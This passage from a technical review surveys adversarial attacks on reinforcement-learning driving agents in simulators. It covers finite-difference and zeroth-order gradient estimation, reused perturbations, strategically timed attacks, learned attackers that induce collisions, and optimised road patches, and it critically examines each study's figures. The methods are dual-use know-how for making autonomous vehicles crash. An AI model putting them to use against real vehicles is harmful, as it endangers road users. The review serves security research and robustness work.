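Here eᵢ is an image with 1 at pixel i and 0 everywhere else. If δ is 0.01 and the two losses are 0.82003 and 0.81997, the estimated gradient is 0.00006 / 0.02 = 0.003. After estimating the gradient for every pixel, the attacker changes each pixel's value by ε in the direction that lowers L.

This finite-difference method takes two queries per pixel, or 14,112 for an 84 × 84 image, if each pixel has only one value or the attacker changes all of a pixel's channels together. The 2019 version lists 12 input channels for the TORCS network, enough for four colour frames. Estimating all 84,672 values separately would take 169,344 queries.

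Pan and colleagues reduce the number of queries with adaptive sampling, which relies on influential pixels tending to lie close together:

1. The attacker picks some pixels at random and estimates their gradients by finite differences.
2. They keep the pixels whose gradient is at least θ in size.
3. They estimate the gradients of the pixels next to these, skipping any they have already measured.
4. They repeat the last two steps for a set number of rounds.

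The researchers prove that this finds influential pixels more efficiently than random sampling if the neighbour of an influential pixel is more likely than a random pixel to be influential. They also bound the total error of the estimated gradient ĝ:

‖ĝ − g‖₁ ≤ S · C · δ² + (d − S) · θ

In this formula, d is the number of pixels, S is the number of influential ones, and C depends on how sharply the loss curves. The first term is the error from using a finite δ, and the second comes from treating the small gradients as zero. The bound assumes the sampling has found every influential pixel and the loss is smooth. A network made of linear pieces has kinks, so in practice the bound is only a guide.

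The table gives Pan and colleagues' TORCS results for attacks that compute a new perturbation for every frame.

| Attack | Queries per image | Return, ε = 0.05 | Return, ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 571.4 | 571.4 |
| White-box FGSM | – | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Surrogate | 0 | 45.2 | 18.6 |
| Finite differences | 14,112 | 11.9 | 14.9 |
| Adaptive, 10 rounds | about 1,230 | 220.6 | 22.3 |
| Adaptive, 20 rounds | about 2,040 | 89.8 | 23.6 |
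| Adaptive, 40 rounds | about 3,500 | 43.2 | 18.9 |

Forty rounds cover about 1,750 pixels, a quarter of the image. The attack doesn't change the other pixels, because it has no gradient for them, but it still reduces the return by 92%. A larger perturbation can make up for fewer queries. At an ε of 0.10, ten rounds do almost as much damage as forty.

These perturbations are fairly large. An ε of 0.05 is about 13 brightness levels out of 255, and 0.10 is about 26, whereas the same paper's Atari experiments used 0.005 and 0.01. The results have no error ranges, so small differences between rows may mean little.

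A return close to zero does not show that the car crashed. The 2019 version splits the TORCS reward into progress and collisions for two white-box attacks, FGSM and a network trained to produce harmful perturbations. The trained network caused more crashes than FGSM, even though FGSM alone removed nearly all the return. There is no such breakdown for the black-box attacks.

### One perturbation for every later frame

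Attacking 500 frames one by one takes about 7 million queries with finite differences and 1.8 million with 40 rounds of adaptive sampling. Consecutive camera frames look much alike, however, so a perturbation that works on one may work on the next. Pan and colleagues averaged the gradients of the first k frames and added the same perturbation to every frame after them:

r = ε · sign[(1/k) Σⱼ ∇L(sⱼ)]

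Here L is a loss the attacker wants to raise. With k = 10 and ε = 0.05, the return fell to 8.6 using white-box gradients and 9.4 using finite differences. Reusing a perturbation was about as damaging as computing a new one for every frame. A fixed random perturbation of the same size left the return at 581.7, slightly above the clean score, so adding a constant pattern to the image was not enough to cause the harm.

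With k = 60, the returns were higher, at 22.6 and 27.4. These totals include any reward the car earned before the attack started, so the higher returns need not mean that the perturbation was weaker. The unattacked car averaged 1.14 points per frame, so even a slow start could account for most of these returns.

Attacking ten frames still takes 141,120 queries. To reduce the number of queries further, the researchers attacked only a fifth of the early frames, choosing those where the victim's Q-values varied most between actions, because wide variation means that the choice of action matters. Attacking twelve such frames out of the first 60 cut the return to 30.3, while attacking the twelve with the least variation cut it only to 302.5. Selecting two of the first ten frames was not enough, and the return stayed at 400.8.

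Combining this selection with adaptive sampling reduced the return to 28.7 at 100 rounds, using about 71,000 queries. At 40 rounds the return was still 334.4, although 40 rounds had been enough when the attacker recomputed the perturbation for each frame. A reused perturbation seems to need better gradient estimates, so the savings from the two techniques do not multiply.

Reuse also worked less well on the Atari racing game Enduro, again against a plain DQN. At an ε of 0.005, finite differences on each frame cut the return from 43 to 2, but the reused perturbation cut it only to 27. With ε doubled, the reused perturbation cut the return to 11. In the 2019 experiments, the attack needed more early frames on Enduro than on TORCS, and 160 frames worked better than 10 or 60.

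Pan and colleagues classify finite differences on each frame as too slow for real time, but reusing a perturbation as fast enough. Adding the perturbation is fast because it takes one addition per pixel, but the queries used to compute it must finish before the attack can start. A simulator can be paused during these queries, unlike a moving car. An attacker could compute the perturbation from recorded frames, but the perturbation would then have to work on a later drive.

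*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021) tested perturbations prepared this way on DQN, PPO and A2C agents playing the Atari games Breakout, Freeway and Pong. A2C is a version of A3C whose workers update the shared weights together. The attacker copies the victim's weights, records one episode, and keeps the frames where the choice of action matters most. For each of these frames, if the current perturbation fails to change the action, the attacker adds the smallest change that does, keeping the total perturbation within ε. The attacker stops once the perturbation changes the action in a large enough share of the frames. With ε at only 0.01, such attacks reduced the agents' performance by up to 100%.

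Adding the finished perturbation took about 0.027 milliseconds per step, compared with 1.8 for earlier attacks. At 60 frames per second, a new frame arrives every 16.7 milliseconds, so both would be fast enough. The bigger advantage is that an attacker can add a perturbation made beforehand to each frame as it arrives. This matters for stacked frames, because an attacker at the camera cannot go back and change the older ones.

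An attacker who can alter the camera's output but not the agent's memory must use the same pattern for every position in the frame stack, because each frame moves through all the positions in turn. Tekgul and Marchal built one variant with a single pattern, which suits this attacker, and another with a different pattern for each position, which does not.

Their attack is white-box, and Pan and colleagues computed their perturbation from the same episode they attacked. An attacker could plausibly build a perturbation from queries one day and use it on a driving agent the next, but neither experiment shows this.

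### Forcing a car to accelerate on the highway

In *Zeroth-Order Optimization Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Lane Changing Algorithms* (2023), Zhang, Azad and colleagues attacked two agents in highway-env that took vehicle positions and speeds as input. One was a plain DQN that chose among the simulator's five lane and speed actions, and the other was a DDPG agent that set acceleration and steering directly.

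They used a method called ZO-SignSGD, which changes all the inputs at once instead of one at a time. At every time step, the attacker nudges the observation x by a small distance μ in q random directions u and records how an objective f changes. They add up the directions, weighted by these changes, and move every input by a fixed step δ against the sign of the total:

ĝ = Σ [(f(x + μu) − f(x)) / μ] · u

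x ← x − δ · sign(ĝ)

The attack runs for up to 100 iterations, though most successful perturbations took fewer than 50. For the DQN, the objective f is the gap between the Q-values of the agent's current action and the attacker's target action, plus a penalty for large perturbations. The target action was always "accelerate" for the DQN and full throttle with a right turn for DDPG.

One round takes q + 1 queries regardless of the number of inputs, which is useful for images but matters less for short lists of readings. The highway agents that Mohan and colleagues attacked have 25 inputs, so ordinary finite differences would estimate the whole gradient in 50 queries.

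The average reward over 100 episodes fell from 310.6 to 108.2 for the DQN and from 232.8 to 45.4 for DDPG, losses of 65% and 80%. Zhang's master's thesis, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Defenses for Automated and Connected Vehicles* (2024), reports the same experiment, so its matching numbers are not a replication. The study does not count collisions. It also does not compare the attack with random noise of the same size, so some of the loss may come from the agents' general sensitivity to wrong readings.

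The perturbations may also be larger than the stated 10% suggests. The researchers allow a sensor value to deviate by 10% and translate this into a change of 0.2 in the scaled observation, which is a tenth of the range from −1 to 1 rather than a tenth of the actual reading. Since the scale covers positions up to 100 metres either way, a change of 0.2 would move a neighbouring car by 20 metres, twice the true distance if that car were 10 metres ahead.

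Zhang and colleagues then continued training both agents on attacked observations, the DQN for 5,000 steps and DDPG for 10,000. Under attack, the DQN's reward rose from 108.2 to 111.1 and DDPG's from 45.4 to 62.4. Without an attack, the retrained agents scored 149.3 and 91.2, so each had lost more than half of its original performance. The researchers suggest that the agents overfitted to the perturbed observations.

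Even the DQN's small gain is doubtful. The paper also lists each reward as a percentage of the theoretical maximum of 450, and the DQN's percentage fell slightly under attack, from 24.89% to 22.78%. The percentages do not match the rewards beside them, and the table does not show which are correct. DDPG's improvement is clearer, but few designers would accept such a loss in normal driving to get it.

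### How realistic the queries are

In a query, the attacker submits an image of their choice and reads the network's response. A car on the road does not allow this because it processes each scene once and moves on. Pan and colleagues instead consider an agent that customers receive as an executable file or use as an online service.

An attacker with a copy of the agent on their own computer can run finite-difference queries in large batches, so 14,112 of them may not be much of an obstacle. But the file also contains the weights, and an attacker who extracts them can use a white-box attack instead. Queries are most useful when encryption or special hardware protects the weights but still lets the attacker feed in images. An online service could limit queries, and 71,000 nearly identical images would be easy to notice. *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of interactions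 by training a model of the environment and practising the attack inside it. It was tested on Atari games and simulated robots, not on driving.

Finite-difference attacks also assume access to raw scores, but a DQN or DDQN driver needs to output only its chosen action. If the attacker sees only that action, both queries will almost always return the same one, and the estimated gradient will be zero. Rounding can have the same effect. In the earlier example, a system that reported losses to three decimal places would return 0.820 both times. Zhang's thesis describes attacks that need only an image classifier's final decision. They start from an image that already produces the wrong decision and gradually move it towards the original. Neither the TORCS study nor the highway study tests such an attack.

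Agents with continuous controls give an attacker more information. A slight change to the image slightly changes the steering angle, so an attacker can estimate gradients from the commands alone, as Zhang and colleagues do with DDPG. An A3C agent that samples from a few fixed actions falls in between. An attacker could estimate its action probabilities by submitting the same image repeatedly and counting how often each action comes up. But 10,000 repeats would measure a probability of 30% only to within about half a percentage point, and changing a single pixel usually shifts it by far less.

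Even with a perfect gradient, the attacker has to get the perturbation into the car. Zhang and colleagues assume the vehicle is already compromised and the attacker can change every sensor reading at any time. Someone with that much access might find it simpler to alter the driving commands, although a small change to the sensors may be harder to detect.

An attacker with a surrogate doesn't need to query the victim or see its scores, but still needs access to its observations. The attacker also needs a training environment and a reward close to the victim's. Behzadan and Munir suggest that an attacker could infer an unknown reward from the agent's behaviour, but their own attacker knew the reward. In TORCS, the attacker also had the victim's simulator. Against a commercial car, an attacker would have to guess the cameras, the image processing and the training roads, and each wrong guess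 could make the surrogate's gradient less useful.

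## Choosing the moments to attack

Most frames of a drive are poor targets. On an empty straight, a car that steers wrongly for one frame can correct itself in the next, but in the middle of a junction it may not have time. In the left-turn task, a car can accelerate at up to 7.6 metres per second squared. If it is crossing oncoming traffic at 7 metres per second, one second of full throttle takes it 3.8 metres further than holding its speed would. That extra distance, about a car's length, may put it in the path of a vehicle that would have passed ahead of it.

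Concentrating attacks on such moments saves computation. It should also give a monitoring system less to notice, which is why researchers often call these attacks stealthy. However, they count attacked steps and do not test whether a detector would catch the attacks.

Finding the best steps to attack is a hard search problem. An episode of 400 steps has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible sets of steps, about 10¹²⁰, and each attack changes the car's later observations. Attackers therefore avoid a full search by choosing steps based on the victim's current outputs, forecasting the next few steps, or training a second network to choose.

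### Waiting for a strong preference

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attack only when the agent strongly prefers one action to another. For A3C, they measure the preference as the difference between the highest and lowest action probabilities:

c(s) = maxₐ π(a | s) − minₐ π(a | s)

For DQN, a softmax with a temperature of 1 first converts the Q-values into probabilities. The attacker intervenes whenever c(s) reaches a threshold β.

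Suppose a DQN driver has three steering actions and the attack threshold β is 0.3. If the Q-values are 2.0, 1.8 and 0.5, the softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.49, 0.40 and 0.11. The gap between the highest and lowest is 0.38, so the attacker attacks. If the Q-values are 1.0, 0.95 and 0.9, the gap is only 0.03, and the attacker waits. The rule would run unchanged on a DDQN's online network, although Lin and colleagues tested only DQN and A3C.

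At the chosen moments, the attacker tries to force the agent's least preferred action. Lin and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's optimisation method, which searches for a small change to the input that produces a chosen output. They stopped the search once no pixel changed by more than 0.007, which is less than two grey levels. In five Atari games, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the return as much, on average, as attacking every step. The DQN agents were more vulnerable than the A3C agents in most of the games, though not in Pong. The researchers suggest that agents that play better may be more robust, but comparing two algorithms provides little evidence for a general trend.

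A threshold that works for one driver may not suit another. If a designer multiplied every reward by ten, a perfectly trained DQN would learn values ten times as large and drive identically. The second situation's values would become 10, 9.5 and 9, the gap would rise from 0.03 to 0.32, and the attacker would attack. The gap also depends on the number of actions. If the best action is worth 1 more than all the others, which are equal, the gap is 0.36 with three actions but only 0.16 with nine.

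The rule also selects the moments when the worst action is hardest to force. With the summed gradient of 28.2 from the earlier example, the flip condition gives the ε needed to force the worst action as 0.053 (nearly 14 grey levels) in the first situation and 0.0035 in the second. An attacker with a tight bound on ε may therefore be unable to force the worst action at the moments that matter most.

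An attacker with an A3C agent's weights can also time attacks using the critic's value estimate, V(s), even though the critic does not steer the trained car. In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) tested this kind of timing with FGSM perturbations against an A3C agent playing Pong. With ε at 0.001, perturbing every tenth frame, or about 125 frames per episode, did little harm. Perturbing only the frames where V(s) exceeded 1.4, about 120 per episode, did far more harm at the same ε, so the timing made the difference.

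They also computed a new perturbation every tenth frame and reused it on the nine frames in between. This was as effective as computing one for every frame, so an attacker can save computation without attacking less often.

In Pong, a high value means that the agent is close to scoring, but for a car rewarded for speed, it more likely means an open road. The critic's estimate would probably peak before a long straight and dip before a tight bend, so an attacker who struck when the value was high, as in Pong, could be attacking at the safest moments. Kos and Song did not test a driving agent.

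### DQN and A3C in the Donkey Car simulator

*Enhanced Adversarial Strategically-Timed Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2020) compared methods for timing attacks on DQN and A3C agents in three simulated environments, including the Donkey Car simulator, where the agents steered from 80 × 80 pixel camera images.

The attacker could disturb an observation in three ways:

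- **Blackout.** Every input value becomes zero, as if a jamming signal had overwhelmed the sensors.
- **Blur.** A Gaussian filter smooths the observation, to imitate errors in combining data from several sensors.
- **FGSM.** The attacker computes a perturbation from a trained DQN, with ε at 0.3. On an 8-bit image this is about 76 grey levels, so it would be easy to see.

Their white-box attacker decides when to strike with a weighted-majority rule, which adds a memory to Lin and colleagues' rule. Each action i has a weight wᵢ, which starts at 1. At each step the attacker computes a cost for every action, wᵢ · exp(−Q(s, aᵢ)), and scales the costs to sum to 1. If the highest and lowest costs differ by more than β, the attacker strikes. Each weight then changes according to

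wᵢ ← wᵢ · exp(−η · Q(s, aᵢ)), with η = √(2 ln d / T)

where d is the number of actions and T the number of steps. Actions with persistently low values gain weight relative to the others. For A3C, the attacker weights the actor's probabilities instead of the costs.

The memory can trigger attacks at unimportant moments. With equal weights, the two situations in the earlier example have gaps of 0.52 and 0.03. If the first situation lasts for ten steps of a 400-step episode, the weights fall to 0.23, 0.26 and 0.69. If the second situation follows, its gap is then 0.42 instead of 0.03. With β at 0.3, the attacker would attack even though the three actions are almost equally good.

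Yang and colleagues support the rule with a bound on its regret, which is the difference between its total cost and that of the best single action in hindsight:

regret ≤ √(2 ln(d) · T)

They describe this bound as constant, but it grows with time. With two actions, it is 11.8 after 100 steps and 118 after 10,000. The average regret per step shrinks from 0.118 to 0.012, which is the usual reason for wanting such a bound. But the bound applies to the weighted costs, not the victim's return, so it does not guarantee that the attacker picks damaging moments.

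The black-box attacker learns when to attack through an evolutionary algorithm, which draws many versions of an attacking network from a probability distribution, lets each one attack, and shifts the distribution towards the versions that did best. The algorithm needs the observations and rewards but not the victim's weights. The attacker's reward is the negative absolute value of the victim's reward, so it is −1 whether the victim gains or loses a point. The attacker therefore has no incentive to cause a penalty, such as one for a crash, and does best when the victim's reward is zero. Only the timing is black-box, because the FGSM noise still requires a network's gradients.

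The table gives the average returns in the Donkey Car simulator.

| Timing of the attacks | DQN | A3C |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.2 ± 0.1 | 1.1 ± 0.4 |
| Random, up to 40 per episode | 0.8 ± 0.5 | 0.8 ± 0.2 |
| Lin and colleagues' rule, β = 0.3 | 0.4 ± 0.1 | 0.6 ± 0.2 |
| Evolved attacker (black-box) | 0.4 ± 0.2 | 0.6 ± 0.3 |
| Weighted-majority rule (white-box) | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0.3 ± 0.2 |

The weighted-majority rule cut the DQN's return by 83% and the A3C agent's by 73%, while random timing left both returns at 0.8. The spreads are too wide to tell which family of agents is more robust. Under the white-box rule, the two agents' returns (0.2 ± 0.1 and 0.3 ± 0.2) overlap, and the A3C agent's return varied widely even without an attack.

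Each figure also averages 30 runs, ten for each type of noise. A DQN return of 0.2 could mean that all three types were equally harmful, or that two reduced the return to zero while the third left it at 0.6, half the clean score. If blackouts caused most of the drop, the result would be weak evidence about the effect of small perturbations.

The weighted rule may do better than the other methods because it attacks more often, not because it times its attacks better. Its weights raise the gap over time, which could lead to more attacks and therefore more damage. Yang and colleagues limited the random attacker to 40 attacks, but they do not report how many steps each of the other methods attacked. Their experiment shows that both a DQN and an A3C driver can lose most of their return to intermittent interference, but it does not show how much of the loss depends on choosing the right moments.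 They also do not count crashes.

### Looking a few steps ahead

A preference for one action at the current step does not reveal where a wrong action will lead. Lin and colleagues' second method, the enchanting attack, plans a whole sequence of actions to bring the agent to a chosen state:

1. A prediction network, trained on recorded play, forecasts the image that would follow a given sequence of actions.
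2. The attacker samples 2,000 sequences and keeps the 400 whose predicted final images are closest to the target. They then draw new sequences similar to those, and repeat the process for five rounds.
3. The attacker perturbs the current frame so that the agent takes the first action of the best sequence.
4. After the agent acts, the attacker plans again from the real next frame, which allows for perturbations that failed.

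The researchers tested the attack on DQN and A3C agents in the same five Atari games. To create a target, they took random actions from a saved point in the game and recorded the resulting state, so every target was reachable. For targets fewer than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the games. It worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predicted images were less accurate.

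An attacker targeting a driving agent would face a similar problem with traffic. A concrete barrier is a fairly predictable target, but to make the victim hit a moving car, the attacker must also predict what that car will do. The planning also takes a lot of computation, since five rounds of 2,000 sequences require 10,000 forecasts before every frame.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a shorter forecast. Their critical point attack compares the future after a forced action with the future if the attacker does nothing. In TORCS, they measured danger by the car's distance d from the centre of the track:

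D = |d(s′ₜ₊₃) − d(sₜ₊₃)|

Here s′ₜ₊₃ is the predicted situation three steps later if the attacker forces a given steering angle now, and sₜ₊₃ is the prediction without an attack. The attacker tries 200 steering angles in the model and attacks if any of them makes D exceed a threshold. The best threshold was about 0.82. If the model predicted a distance of 0.05 without an attack and 0.90 after a hard left turn, D would be 0.85 and the attacker would force the turn.

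The first victim was a DDPG agent that received sensor readings and set a continuous steering angle. It does not output action probabilities, so Lin and colleagues' rule does not apply. When Sun and colleagues carried out the forced actions in the simulator, they found that their model had identified the critical moments with 81.5% accuracy. They report that a single attacked step usually caused a collision or a loss of control, but give average returns instead of a collision rate.

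The comparison with Lin and colleagues' rule used an A3C driver with seven steering choices. Their rule had to attack about 80 of the 400 steps to do as much damage as the critical point attack did with one. It mostly chose steps on a straight, where the agent had strong preferences between actions because it could earn the most reward. The critical point attack tended to pick steps near a corner, where the car was less stable. For this driver, a strong preference was therefore a poor guide to when an attack would be most dangerous.

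Attacking at a single step required much preparation. Sun and colleagues trained the prediction model on about 20 million frames from the victim's training, and the attacker also needs a copy of the victim to predict its responses. They also had to choose the danger measure, D, by hand. Because D ignores direction, it gives a high score to a forced turn that returns a badly placed car to the centre of the track. They assume that the Carlini and Wagner method can always force the chosen action, but do not report how much it had to change the TORCS sensor readings.

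### Attackers that learn their own timing

Sun and colleagues' second method, the antagonist attack, uses reinforcement learning to train a separate network to choose when to attack and which action to force. The network's reward is the negative of the victim's, and the method needs no forecast or hand-designed danger measure. It defeated agents in Atari games and simulated robot tasks by attacking at five or fewer steps, but the researchers did not test it in TORCS.

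*Less is More* (Fan, Lei et al., 2024) adapts this idea to the unprotected left turn in SUMO. The attacker is a PPO network that receives the victim's observation, the victim's planned acceleration, and the number of attacks left. It outputs a switch, which determines whether to attack, and a lure, which is the target acceleration for the victim. FGSM or PGD then computes a perturbation to produce that acceleration. The attacker receives a reward of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

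The victims were PPO, SAC and TD3 drivers and a fourth agent, FNI-RL, whose designers added an estimate of danger to make it drive more safely. Episodes lasted at most 30 steps. The paper's headline claim is a collision rate of more than 90% within three attacks in most cases. The results under normal traffic, from 100 test episodes for each combination, support a weaker statement:

| Victim | Collisions without attack | FGSM: collisions (average attacks) | PGD: collisions (average attacks) |
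|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 96% (2.51) | 96% (2.66) |
| SAC | 0% | 88% (2.70) | 98% (3.38) |
| TD3 | 20% | 94% (2.04) | 90% (2.07) |
| FNI-RL | 2% | 94% (2.78) | 89% (3.03) |

Only four of the eight combinations have a collision rate above 90% and average three attacks or fewer. In heavier traffic, three do. In lighter traffic, none do, and the collision rates are just 64% to 84%, probably because there are fewer cars to hit.

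An average of three attacks per episode also allows some episodes to have more than three. When Fan and colleagues capped the number of attacks during testing, collision rates exceeded 70% within three to four attacks in most cases. That is still a severe failure rate, and it is a better estimate of what a strictly limited attacker can do.

Some of the victims were weak drivers. They trained for only 12,000 steps. Without any attack, the TD3 car crashed in a fifth of episodes, and the PPO car crashed in 32% of episodes in light traffic. The attacker's reward counts every collision, including those the victim would have had anyway.

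Attacking at every step caused collisions in 79% to 100% of episodes under normal traffic but took 17 to 23 attacks on average, so attacking at a few well-chosen steps was about as harmful as attacking continuously. The study also tested an attacker that forced random accelerations at nearly every step and one that overrode the acceleration command directly. None of these attackers applied the learned lure at a few random moments, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from good timing and how much from a good choice of action.

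Fan and colleagues combine collisions and attacks into an efficiency score, the collision rate multiplied by e^(−0.05 × average attacks). In FGSM attacks on the PPO driver, the learned attacker scores 0.85 and the attacker that never pauses scores 0.41. This gap depends heavily on the constant 0.05. With a constant of 0.01, the scores would be 0.94 and 0.82. The paper also reports an average gain of 160% over continuous attacks in normal traffic, but the scores in its table give about 120%.

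The timing network needs only the victim's observations and actions, but FGSM and PGD need gradients from either the victim or a surrogate. The paper describes no surrogate, so the attack is not black-box in the usual sense, although the researchers call it that.

Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, address a weakness of such attackers, which is that a strict limit on attacks gives them few chances to learn what works. The researchers collected successful attacks by earlier attackers in several scenarios and trained a group of networks, which they call the expert, to imitate them. A new attacker then trains with PPO and pays a penalty for departing from the expert's choices. The weight of the penalty is

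weight = η · (average shortfall from the best possible return)ᵏ

so the attacker relies less on the expert as it improves. If k were 2 and the best return 1, raising the collision rate from 20% to 80% would cut the weight to a sixteenth. This matters because a permanent penalty would hold the attacker close to the expert's mistakes.

They tested the method in SUMO on the left turn and on merging from a slip road, with at most four attacks per episode and an ε of 0.05. These victims rarely crashed when not attacked. The collision rates below are averages over five independently trained attackers.

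| Victim and task | No attack | Learned attacker without expert | With expert (average attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, left turn | 2% | 55% | 64% (3.1) |
| PPO, merging | 0% | 83% | 83% (2.7) |
| SAC, left turn | 1% | 72% | 81% (2.7) |
| SAC, merging | 1% | 70% | 70% (3.0) |
| TD3, left turn | 1% | 39% | 81% (2.9) |
| TD3, merging | 0% | 66% | 56% (3.1) |

Guidance from the expert raised the average collision rate by about eight percentage points, but by less than two if the left turn against the TD3 driver is excluded. In that left turn, results varied widely between training runs for the unguided attackers but were almost identical for the guided ones, so the expert seems mainly to have prevented failed training. The guided attacker did worse than the unguided one against the TD3 driver in the merging task. It may have relied on poor advice for too long, since the expert alone caused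 collisions in only 16% of merging episodes against the PPO driver.

These rates are mostly below those in *Less is More*, but the two papers used different victims and limits. The newer attack also computes each perturbation in 50 steps of ε/50. As with the ten-step PGD in RoAd-RL, such small steps may not use all of the permitted change, so a stronger perturbation method might have caused more crashes.

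CARLA results suggest that three attacks will not be enough in every setting. Xiong and Chang attacked by delaying sensor data, about 24 to 26 times in episodes of at most 50 steps, and recorded collision rates of 35.6% for PPO, 18.2% for SAC and 18.6% for DARRL. Without an attack, the rates were between 2.8% and 6.8%. An attacker who delays data can only use readings the car has actually received, whereas the SUMO attackers can compute a perturbation for the exact acceleration they want. The left turn also makes the attack easier, because the victim controls only its speed and crosses a stream of oncoming cars.

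The CARLA study includes a better test of timing than the SUMO papers do. An attacker that delayed a randomly chosen sensor at random moments used nearly all of its 30 attacks, yet the PPO driver crashed in only 4% of episodes. The learned attacker used the same kind of delay less often and caused almost nine times as many crashes. It also chose which sensor to delay, so timing may not account for the whole difference.

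Xiong and Chang also let a training episode continue for a limited time after the attacker's last attack, and reward the attacker if a crash follows. In *Less is More*, the episode ends as soon as the attacker has used its last attack, so the attacker gets no reward for a collision two steps later.

Xiong and Chang also tried a learned attacker that adds PGD perturbations at chosen moments. It caused collisions in 16.8% of episodes for both PPO and SAC, and in 32.2% for DARRL. DARRL was designed to withstand perturbed observations, but Xiong and Chang trained all their victim agents on clean observations. Wei and colleagues train their driving agent specifically against sparse attacks because they think a few critical moments account for many failures.

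## Patterns on the road and altered road conditions

An attacker who paints a shape on the road, or puts up a sign beside it, needs no access to the car's sensors or software, but cannot adjust the pattern as the car approaches. The pattern also moves through the camera image as the car moves, whereas a digital perturbation, even one reused for every frame, always falls on the pixels the attacker chose.

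The pattern's apparent size also changes as the car approaches. Suppose a camera 1.2 metres above the road produces an image 84 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view. A one-metre square painted on the road covers about a quarter of a pixel at 20 metres and about 13 pixels at 5 metres. A small pattern therefore has almost no effect until the car is very close, so attackers use large, high-contrast shapes. They limit the shapes' size, number and position rather than keeping ε small.

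The pattern must also keep working when the car corrects its steering. After a swerve, the next frame shows the pattern and the lane markings from a new angle, so a pattern that changes the action in one frame may not work for the whole approach.

### Optimising one pattern over a whole drive

Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*, attack an actor-critic agent in CarRacing. The attacker fixes a rectangular grey patch to the ground beside the track and picks a target image that shows the car somewhere it should not be. The search for the patch then works as follows:

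1. From the car's position, speed and steering angle, the attacker calculates where the patch lies in the current view.
2. They warp the patch to fit that view and paste it into the frame.
3. They run the victim's policy on the altered frame to get its steering, acceleration and braking.
4. A learned model predicts the next frame from the current scene and these actions, and the attacker measures how far the prediction is from the target image.
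5. The simulator carries out the actions, and the attacker repeats the first four steps on the new frame until 25 time steps have passed.
6. The attacker adds up the 25 differences, computes the gradient of the total for every pixel of the patch, updates the patch and restarts the drive.

The search takes 1,000 of these drives. In symbols, the altered frame and the loss are

õₜ = oₜ · (1 − mₜ) + pₜ · mₜ

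L = Σₜ ‖ôₜ₊₁ − o_target‖²

where oₜ is the clean frame, pₜ is the warped patch, mₜ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ôₜ₊₁ is the predicted next frame.

The attacker needs the learned model because the simulator provides no gradient. It shows what happens after one steering action, but not how a slightly different action would have changed the next frame. In the model, one network compresses each frame into a short code, and a recurrent network predicts the next code. Buddareddygari and colleagues trained both networks on the victim's drives, with random noise added to its actions. Without the noise, the car would rarely have left the track, and the model could not have learned to predict the outcome the attacker wants.

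The published algorithm takes each new frame from the simulator, so the gradient cannot pass back through that frame. An early action affects the gradient of later steps mainly through the car's calculated position, which determines where the patch appears. The method may therefore be better at finding a patch that changes each action a little than one that causes a chain of mistakes.

### A patch beside the track

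The victim receives CarRacing's overhead view as a stack of four greyscale frames and outputs continuous control values. The patch measures 25 × 30 pixels, about 8% of CarRacing's standard 96 × 96 image, and ε is 0.9.

The patch replaces the scene instead of being added to it, so by the formula above ε limits the patch's own grey values and not, as usual, the change to the image. An ε of 0.9 allows almost any grey from black to white. Even an ε of 0.1 would give a nearly black rectangle, which a person would notice at once.

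The researchers tested one straight and two bends, each with a target state off the track. As a control, they used ten patches of random grey values for each scenario. The action error in the table is the mean squared difference between the car's actions with and without the patch.

| Scenario | Patch | Action error | Change in reward over 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Random | 0.064 | 0% |
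| Straight | Optimised | 0.126 | −17.7% |
| Left turn | Random | 0.069 | 0% |
| Left turn | Optimised | 0.138 | −32.3% |
| Right turn | Random | 0.046 | −10.7% |
| Right turn | Optimised | 0.062 | −32.2% |

The optimised patch did more harm than random patches in every scenario, so the pattern's design matters, not just the presence of an unfamiliar object. On the right turn, though, random patches alone caused a third of the reward loss. Action error predicts harm poorly. The optimised patch on the right turn changed the actions less than a random patch on the straight did, but it reduced the car's reward by 32%, while the random patch did not reduce it at all.

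The car ended up near the target position but not in the target orientation. On the straight, the target image showed it completely off the road to the right, but after 25 steps it was only partly off. Buddareddygari and colleagues do not follow it further, so the results do not show whether it would have recovered after passing the patch.

The location tests moved the finished patch around the straight scenario without optimising it again. The attack was as effective or stronger when the patch was closer to the track, and weaker when it was farther away and partly out of view. The patch therefore does not need exact placement, as long as the agent can see all of it. But each search restarts the same drive with the same random seed, and the location test varies only the patch's position. A real attacker would also face cars arriving at different speeds and positions in the lane.

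Over 25 steps, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.9 roughly doubled the action error, from 0.064 to 0.126, but reduced the attacker's loss only from 0.090 to 0.076. At an ε of 0.1, the optimised patch changed the car's actions no more than random patches had. Extending the attack to 30 steps raised the loss slightly, to 0.078, because the patch left the agent's view before the end. The attacker therefore has to choose a target that the car can reach while the patch is still visible.

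The attack assumes that the attacker has the victim's weights, a model of how the scene changes and a model of how the car moves. Buddareddygari and colleagues argue that assuming the two models is realistic, since anyone can film a stretch of highway and vehicle dynamics are common knowledge, but they list the need for the weights as a limitation. The top-down view also makes the task easier, because the patch moves and rotates in the image but does not grow as it would in front of a forward-facing camera.

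It is not clear which actor-critic algorithm the researchers attacked. The paper calls it a "model-free Actor-Critic algorithm" and cites the 2016 paper by Mnih and colleagues that introduced A3C, but never names A3C. The project page, *Targeted Physical Adversarial Attacks on AD* (Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), is no more specific. The training details fit A3C poorly. The researchers report a batch size of 128, which is more typical of PPO, while Mnih and colleagues used five steps or fewer per update in their A3C experiments. The experiment shows that a patch can mislead one actor-critic agent, but counting it as a result for A3C would be a guess.

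### Black lines in CARLA

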